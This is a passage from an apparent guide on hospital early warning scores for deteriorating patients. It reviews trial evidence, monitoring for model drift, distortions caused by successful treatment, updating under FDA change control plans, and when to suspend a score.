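Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor sends its alerts to remote nurses, who read the patient's record and contact the hospital's rapid response team. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared outcomes with and without this programme among patients who reached the alert threshold. The risk of death within 30 days of reaching the threshold was 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

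The reduction is about the same size as in New Jersey, and the 30-day count avoids the hospice problem. But the study did not randomise patients, and Edelson and colleagues point out that it did not demonstrate an improvement in the process of care. A study of an earlier version of eCART did find changes in care, with more and earlier transfers to intensive care and more frequent vital-sign checks. It also found fewer deaths among patients at elevated risk. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* also reports that alerts at its New York hospital made escalation of care 43% more likely and deaths less likely.

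In their Stanford study of the Epic index, Gallo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison. It compares patients just above the alert threshold of 65 with those just below it. A patient at 66 and a patient at 64 are about equally ill, but only the first triggers an alert, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert. The method needs no randomisation, and a large hospital could use it on its own data. However, it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about those at 90.

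At Stanford, patients who crossed the threshold appeared less likely to need an escalation of care, which the study defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. In New Jersey, calls to the rapid response team went up, but the hospitals saw these calls as part of the treatment rather than a bad outcome, and took the increase as a sign that the system was working. Both readings can be reasonable, since at Stanford the nurse and physician met first and might resolve the problem themselves. But a hospital has to decide in advance how it will count these calls, because otherwise it can claim success whether they rise or fall.

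The randomised evidence is mixed. Sim and colleagues cite a trial by Haegdorens and colleagues in which a rapid response system using NEWS did not significantly reduce unplanned transfers to intensive care, cardiac arrests or unexpected deaths. The trial may have missed a modest benefit, but its result is a reason to doubt that adding a score is enough to improve these outcomes.

The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, had a much better result. Its software analyses nursing documentation as nurses enter it, rather than relying mainly on vital signs. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the software and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the units with the software also had shorter stays.

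Because this trial was randomised, it is the best evidence that an early warning system can reduce deaths. It also fits the earlier evidence that nurses notice trouble that vital signs don't show. However, the 42% relative reduction among all patients is far larger than Kaiser's 16% among patients at high risk. The sample is also smaller than 60,000 admissions suggests, because the patients came from 74 units and those on the same unit shared staff. Another trial should confirm the size of the effect. The result also does not transfer to a score based mainly on vital signs, since NEJM Journal Watch describes the results for such scores as mixed.

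Much of the favourable evidence comes from organisations that built, sold or ran the system they studied. Hospitals that try a score, see no change and switch it off rarely publish their results, so published results are probably better than what hospitals typically see.

### Running a controlled study

To detect a fall in the death rate from 23.1% to 19.8% with 80% power, a trial would need about 2,400 high-risk patients in each group, and more if it randomised whole wards. Most hospitals would have to join with others to recruit that many.

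A Danish trial tests an individualised early warning score in eight hospitals. According to its listing on Veeva, a clinical trials site, four hospitals use the new score for six and a half months while the other four keep the current one, and then they swap. Each hospital serves as its own comparison, and a bad influenza season affects both groups at once. The researchers leave out the first two weeks and last four weeks of each period because staff are still adjusting. One weakness of the design is that staff who have learned to look for certain patients while using the new score may keep doing so after their hospital returns to the current one.

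Some studies suggest that alerts save lives, but the findings conflict and alerts have drawbacks. This weakens the objection, which some clinicians may raise, that withholding alerts is unethical. Patients in the comparison group would still have NEWS2, routine observations and staff who can call for help. A hospital group that cannot install the software everywhere at once can also randomise the order in which wards receive it, which allows a fair comparison without permanently denying any ward the system.

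### A weak score in a strong programme

The Epic Deterioration Index was among the least accurate scores compared at Yale, yet deaths fell at New Jersey hospitals after they began using it. These findings are compatible because the Yale comparison measured how well a score identifies deteriorating patients, including how many it misses, while the New Jersey study measured what happened to patients after the index had flagged them and a team had responded.

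The New Jersey study included only patients who reached the high-risk category, so its death rate excluded those who deteriorated at lower scores. Such patients were the index's main weakness at Yale, where a threshold of 54 missed 46% of stays with a deterioration. New Jersey's threshold of 60 would probably miss more. Deaths could therefore fall among flagged patients without any change for the rest.

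The benefit also depends on each step after the alert. The number of patients helped is roughly:

deteriorations × share flagged × share of alerts answered in time × share of those patients whom treatment helps

A score's accuracy limits how many patients a programme can help, but the number it does help also depends on how staff respond to alerts. At the example hospital, which has 200 deteriorations a month, a score might flag 50% of them. If staff answered 90% of those alerts in time and helped 20% of the patients they reached, the programme would help 18 patients a month. With a score that flags 70%, it would help only 14 if staff answered half the alerts in time, and about 25 if they answered 90%.

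RWJBarnabas Health similarly credits the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls. Another hospital therefore cannot expect the same result from switching on the Epic index alone. The study also does not show whether the index was necessary. A team that responded just as reliably to NEWS might have done as well or better, since NEWS was more accurate at Yale.

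A trial could settle this by giving every hospital the same response team and randomising only the score that triggers it. Until then, a hospital with limited money should fund the team before a new score. The team can start responding to NEWS2 alerts right away while the hospital tests a machine-learned score without showing its results to clinicians.

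## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the system

A score that passes every test before launch can still become less accurate, because patients, devices, charting habits and treatments change while the model's weights stay the same. Any such change that alters the system's performance is called drift. The hospital has to notice drift, find its cause, and be able to correct the score or switch it off.

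Regulators leave the choice of monitoring method to hospitals and developers. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

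### What to watch

The table shows a monitoring plan for the example hospital, and the limits in it are invented. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a figure.

| Measure | Needs outcomes? | How often | Who looks | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that arrive complete and on time, by ward | No | Daily | Ward manager | 5 points below the ward's usual share for two days |
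| Distribution of each vital sign | No | Weekly | Head of clinical data | Average more than three standard errors from its usual value |
| Share of patient-days with an alert | No | Weekly | Lead doctor for deteriorating patients | Outside 4.6–7.6% (usual figure 6.1%) |
| Time from alert to bedside examination | No | Weekly | Chief nurse | More than one alert in ten without an examination within 30 minutes |
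| Sensitivity and number of missed deteriorations | Yes | Monthly | Lead doctor for deteriorating patients | Sensitivity of 53% or less |
| Calibration | Yes | Every three months | Head of clinical data | Deteriorations in any score band 20% above or below the expected number |
| Results by patient group | Yes | Monthly, as a running total | Clinical safety officer | Running total reaches 150 (explained below) |

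The first four measures are available within hours or days. The others depend on patient outcomes, and the delay varies with the outcome. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four AI systems in live use at one healthcare organisation. Outcomes for a ward deterioration score usually reached the record within 24 to 72 hours, while those for a sepsis score took 3 to 14 days. Most of the delay in judging a deterioration score therefore comes from collecting enough outcomes, since each one is available quickly.

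Reaching a limit should start an investigation, and the named person should have a deadline for finding the cause. Limits also need to be wide enough that staff take them seriously. The example hospital tracks six vital signs on each of 14 wards, which makes 84 weekly charts. With limits at two standard errors, about four charts a week would cross them by chance. With limits at three standard errors, about one chart a month would.

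The hospital should count the same thing each time it checks the system's performance. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% of later ones. A hospital that started admitting more patients for short stays would therefore see a larger share of its scores reach the threshold, even if the model worked as well as before.

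### Four sources of drift

Statisticians distinguish changes in the inputs (covariate shift), in how common the outcome is (label shift), and in the risk associated with a given set of inputs (concept drift). On a ward, one event can cause all three, so it is easier to look for the event than to distinguish the changes.

If the hospital opens a cancer ward, the score will process more readings of fever and fast pulse, and the same readings may carry a different risk in patients whose treatment weakens their immune system. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of an American veterans' health system, identifies changes in patients' characteristics and in how often the outcome occurs as the two primary causes of drift.

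Replacing monitors with more accurate ones can make a model's predictions worse until someone refits the model. Suppose a hospital replaces oximeters that read 1.5 percentage points too high in patients with darker skin with accurate ones. These patients' readings drop although their blood oxygen has not changed. NEWS2 becomes more accurate, but a machine-learned score fitted to the old readings may now overestimate their risk.

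*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that the Israeli organisation Clalit Health Services uses to rank chronically ill patients by their risk of hospital admission, so that nurses can follow them up. In mid-2023, monitoring of the model's inputs showed a change in the distribution of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Researchers then ran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction. The case study suggests that this input carried too little weight to affect predictions much, but the same shift in a more important input could have done so.

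If a campaign persuaded staff to count breaths for a full minute instead of entering a respiratory rate out of habit, alerts in the earlier example would rise from 549 to 610 a month and sensitivity from 54% to 60%. A manager who saw only the extra alerts might raise the alert threshold and lose the gain in sensitivity.

Suppose wards introduce a new treatment, high-flow oxygen, so that 40 of the 200 patients a month who would have gone to intensive care recover on the ward. If the system flagged 60% of those 40, correct alerts fall from 120 to 96 and the positive predictive value falls from 20% to 16%. The score still detects illness as well as before, but fewer of the ill patients go on to have a recorded deterioration.

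### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

The best-documented suspension of such a system dates from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

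The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts. A later count confirmed that alerts had increased at about that time.

The researchers did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. But hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis, which calls for antibiotics, so even a correct alert might prompt the wrong treatment for a viral illness. These figures don't show whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

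The weekly figures also show why a hospital should track alerts as a share of patients. In the week that began seven days after the first case, 10.6% of patients had an alert, a higher share than in any of the previous eight weeks. The total number of alerts, at 911 a day, was still well within its range for those eight weeks and did not leave it until a week later.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

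Kopanitsa followed the four systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. For the ward deterioration score, the area under the curve was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Calibration worsened earlier and by more, with the calibration slope falling from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71 over the same periods. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means high estimates are too high and low ones too low.

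If Kopanitsa fitted the slope together with the reported intercept of −0.36, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an observed risk of about 41% in the later period, and a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to an observed risk of about 8%. A hospital that checked only the area under the curve would have seen little wrong in the first six months.

For the same score, missing and late data were better warning signs of poorer calibration than changes in patient demographics. The link with missing inputs was about eight times as strong (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.05). The inputs that went missing more often included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. The result conflicts with the veterans' study, which emphasised patient characteristics, but a ward score depends on readings from the past few hours, so late data should affect it more than they affect a long-term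 risk score.

Kopanitsa's study has a single author at one Russian organisation, and it does not name the products. It also shows association, not cause. Part of the apparent drift could result from successful treatment, because if staff treat high-scoring patients successfully, fewer of them deteriorate and their predicted risk looks too high. Successful treatment would not explain why the low estimates were too low, but missing readings could, if the software treated them as normal.

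In an informal extension of their study, Joshi and colleagues found that their deterioration model was stable from January to September 2025, with fewer false alerts than NEWS2 throughout. This is weak evidence of long-term stability because the developers checked their own model over only about eight months, but it is a reason to review a model's performance before any scheduled retraining.

### How large a drop the hospital can detect

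The example hospital has 200 deteriorations a month and a sensitivity of 60%. The standard error of one month's sensitivity is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A fall to 50% is 2.9 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. In a patient group with 20 deteriorations a month, the standard error is 11 points and the same fall is only 0.9 standard errors.

The limit of 53% in the monitoring plan follows from this. If sensitivity is still 60%, the hospital will reach the limit by chance in about one month in 40. If sensitivity has fallen to 50%, it will do so in about four months out of five. For the group of 20, an equally strict limit would be 13 missed patients. After a fall to 50%, the hospital would reach that limit in only 13% of months and would take nearly eight months on average to notice the fall.

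A running total, which statisticians call a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, uses the data better than separate monthly tests. For this group, the hospital adds 11 points for each deterioration the system misses and subtracts 9 for each one it flags, never letting the total drop below zero. At 60% sensitivity, the total falls by an average of one point per deterioration (0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 9 = −1), so it stays near zero. At 50%, it rises by an average of one point. With a limit of 150, the chart would detect this fall in sensitivity after about 115 deteriorations on average, or just under six months, and would give a false signal about once every five years.

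Six months is still a long time, because in that period the system would miss about 12 more patients from that group than it would have at 60%. If ten hospitals each contributed 20 deteriorations a month from that group to a pooled count, one month would be enough.

### How successful alerts distort the figures

These calculations are valid only if alerts do not affect the recorded outcome, which is no longer the case once staff respond to them. If timely treatment prevents the predicted outcome, the alert is counted as a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the model whose alerts lead to the most successful treatment can therefore appear to be the least accurate.

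Suppose staff at the example hospital prevent 30 of the 120 deteriorations that the system correctly flags each month.

| | Without treatment | After successful treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deteriorations | 200 | 170 |
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 120 of 610 (20%) | 90 of 610 (15%) |
| Missed deteriorations | 80 | 80 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 53% |

Sensitivity reaches the limit at which the hospital acts because the alerts are working, so a baseline from silent running would be misleading once the system goes live.

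The number of missed deteriorations is more informative here, because those patients had no alert that could change their treatment. If sensitivity drops while misses stay at about 80 per 10,000 patient-days, successful treatment is a likely explanation. If misses rise to 100, the score or its data have probably worsened. This check is less precise, since the rise is about 2.2 standard errors rather than 2.9. It can also fail if staff spend so much time on alerts that they neglect other patients.

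Retraining a model on records of patients treated because of its alerts can do more damage than misreading a chart. Suppose 30% of patients with a breathing rate of 28 breaths per minute used to deteriorate, and prompt treatment has reduced this to 10%. A model retrained on the new records would estimate their risk at 10% and might stop sending alerts for them. Staff would then respond more slowly, and the risk would rise again.

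*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that repeated retraining may not correct this. In its example, a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and clinicians treat in proportion to the score. The score can settle at 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than they need.

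The feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of surviving severe lung failure. The hospital reserves a machine that adds oxygen to the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance, so doctors withhold it and the patients die. The next version of the model, trained on these deaths, puts such patients' chance of survival at zero. A hospital that used an early warning score to ration intensive care beds could create the same cycle.

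### Three ways to correct for treatment

**Review of sampled cases**, described earlier for overrides, does not rely on the outcome. It puts no patient at risk, but it takes staff time and is imprecise. If a reviewer judges 40% of 50 sampled alerts to be justified, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

Reviewers' standards can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) is about AI systems that judge other clinical AI, but its advice also suits human reviewers. It recommends rescoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to check whether the judge has changed. It also recommends that clinicians review fresh cases, because the fixed set can't represent current patients. The example hospital could mix ten already labelled records into each month's 50.

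**Modelling of treatment** estimates statistically what would have happened without the alert. The simplest method uses only patients who received no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this distorts overall measures such as the area under the curve, because untreated patients mostly have low scores. Calibration can still be valid because it is checked among patients with the same score. For example, the hospital checks whether 10% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 10% deteriorated.

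This works only if no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and the outcome. That is doubtful on a ward, where nurses call for help when a patient looks ill. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still detect a change in calibration if the resulting bias is constant. But the bias will probably change if staff come to trust the score more over time. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) makes a related point about readmissions, where clinicians who trust a model give more follow-up to patients it rates as high-risk.

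As clinicians come to trust the system, they also leave fewer patients with high scores untreated, which can delay detection of a fault. Feng and colleagues tested their version of the CUSUM chart on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart signalled a loss of calibration in the unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated. They advise using separate data for retraining and monitoring.

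**Withholding alerts** gives the cleanest comparison. The hospital randomly chooses some patients whose scores staff will not see, treats them as it would without the software, and uses their records to test or retrain the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that the group must be random, and that patients who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute. They acknowledge that the method looks ethically doubtful, but argue that refusing it can be worse because the alternatives expose all future patients to an inaccurate score, while withholding scores affects only a small group. Under their assumptions, the total cost with a well-chosen group grows in proportion to the two-thirds power of the number of patients, so it is only four times as high for a population eight times as large.

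The harm from withholding alerts seems too great for a single hospital to justify. If the example hospital withheld alerts for 5% of patients, it would withhold about six correct alerts a month. If one missing alert in ten leads to serious harm, as in earlier examples, about seven patients a year would be seriously harmed. The hospital would gain data on 120 deteriorations undistorted by alerts, enough to measure sensitivity to within nine percentage points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' worked case is also less urgent, since it concerns an early-pregnancy score that guides months of preventive aspirin.

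Sampled review, together with a count of missed deteriorations, is the best routine method for a hospital. Modelling suits the developer better, because the developer has statisticians and data from many sites. A hospital should withhold alerts only in a controlled study, and should stop withholding them once it has good evidence that they help.

### Updating the score

Hospitals seldom report updates. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that 13% had been updated after implementation. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decline.

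The smallest change that fixes the problem is usually the safest. If a data feed has failed, the hospital should repair it. If the system ranks patients by risk well but overstates their risks, recalibration can correct the estimates without changing the ranking. Refitting the weights makes sense when the ranking has worsened, and it needs the most testing.

Each stored score should be recorded with the model version, the alert threshold and the rules for checking and filling in readings. Otherwise, nobody can say afterwards why a patient had no alert. The hospital should change one of these at a time where it can, because if it introduces a new model and a new threshold on the same day, any change in alerts will be hard to interpret.

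To retest, the hospital can run both versions on the same patients, with only the old one sending alerts. Suppose that of 200 deteriorations, the new version flags 10 that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one flagged. It then flags 10 fewer overall, a drop of five percentage points, or 1.8 standard errors. If the hospital instead tested the two versions in different months, the same drop would be only one standard error, because the patients would differ as well. Clinicians should also read the 20 newly missed cases, since a shared feature, such as lung disease, could reveal a fault that doesn't show in the totals.

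In the United States, a developer can get permission for some updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the developer to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the developer then needs no new application for each change the plan covers.

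FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance gives a hypothetical example close to an early warning score. Intensive care software detects the onset of instability from monitor signals, and the developer plans to retrain it to send fewer false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original. The developer can release the update if it follows the plan and the retrained model meets both conditions. If the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins, the developer cannot advertise this without a new application, because the plan did not include it.

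Even if an update met the plan's conditions, a loss of five percentage points would mean 10 more missed deteriorations a month at the example hospital. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor for the permitted margin, the results by patient group, notice before each update, and a way to return to the previous version. The FDA's list of questions for developers includes whether there is a plan to roll back an update.

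### Incidents and suspension

A single case can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the monthly figures. When a patient comes to serious harm after a wrong or missing alert, the hospital should save the readings with their times, the score, the software version and the record of who responded, because a later correction to the record may erase the evidence. The reviewer traces the chain from measurement to treatment to find the failure, then searches for other patients affected by the same fault. For example, if one ward's breathing rates have been going into the wrong field, other patients currently on that ward may also be at risk.

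The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to report serious incidents, as described earlier. American hospitals must already report to the FDA and the manufacturer, within ten working days, any death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Staff should also report near misses internally, since the hospital will learn more slowly if it waits for deaths.

The hospital has to decide what counts as a failure before one occurs. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* (2021) recommends a clear definition of failure and a plan for safely removing the system, including when technical support ends because the company has closed. For systems that nobody can monitor adequately, it suggests a licence that expires after a short period unless the system passes validation again. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model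 has an expiry date, though it is usually unstated.

The example hospital might adopt these criteria:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores appear against the wrong patients, or readings enter the wrong field | Switch off the score immediately |
| Alerts rise or fall by a third within a day of an update | Restore the previous version, then investigate |
| Staff leave more than one alert in ten unexamined after 30 minutes, two weeks running | Raise the threshold or add staff; suspend alerts if neither works |
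| Sensitivity stays at 53% or less for two months and missed deteriorations have risen | Correct the score; suspend it if it does no better than NEWS2 for the same number of alerts |
| The developer ends support | Retire the score by a planned date |

Suspending the score would lose the example hospital four correct alerts a day. The veterans' study warns against decommissioning an algorithm too early, and successful treatment can make a good score look as if it should be withdrawn. If the score's performance declines slowly, the hospital should therefore check the missed cases before acting. If a fault mixes up patients, the nurse in charge of the hospital at night should be able to switch off the score without waiting for a committee. Turning it back on should require a successful test and the clinical safety officer's approval.

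Few hospitals seem to publish accounts of switching a system off. Two examples are Michigan's pause and UC Davis Health's withdrawal of its chest sensor, described earlier, but neither includes figures on what happened to patients afterwards.

### Practising the fallback

If the hospital suspends only the machine-learned score, the electronic record can still calculate NEWS2. If the whole record system fails, nurses have to add up the points on paper, and those who trained after the software arrived may never have done so on a real shift.

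At six rounds a day, 333 patients need about 2,000 totals. If each takes 30 seconds, the work adds nearly 17 hours of nursing time a day, or 70 minutes per ward. An error rate of 5% would produce 100 wrong totals a day, and some would put a patient in the wrong response band.

Each ward could practise working without the electronic system twice a year, including on a night shift. For an hour, nurses chart their own patients on paper while the system continues in the background, and a colleague compares the totals. The exercise should also include an invented patient with a total of 7, to test whether the nurse knows whom to call when the system sends no alert. Paper charts, pens and a printed list of phone numbers have to be kept on the ward, because nobody can print charts or lists when the network is down.
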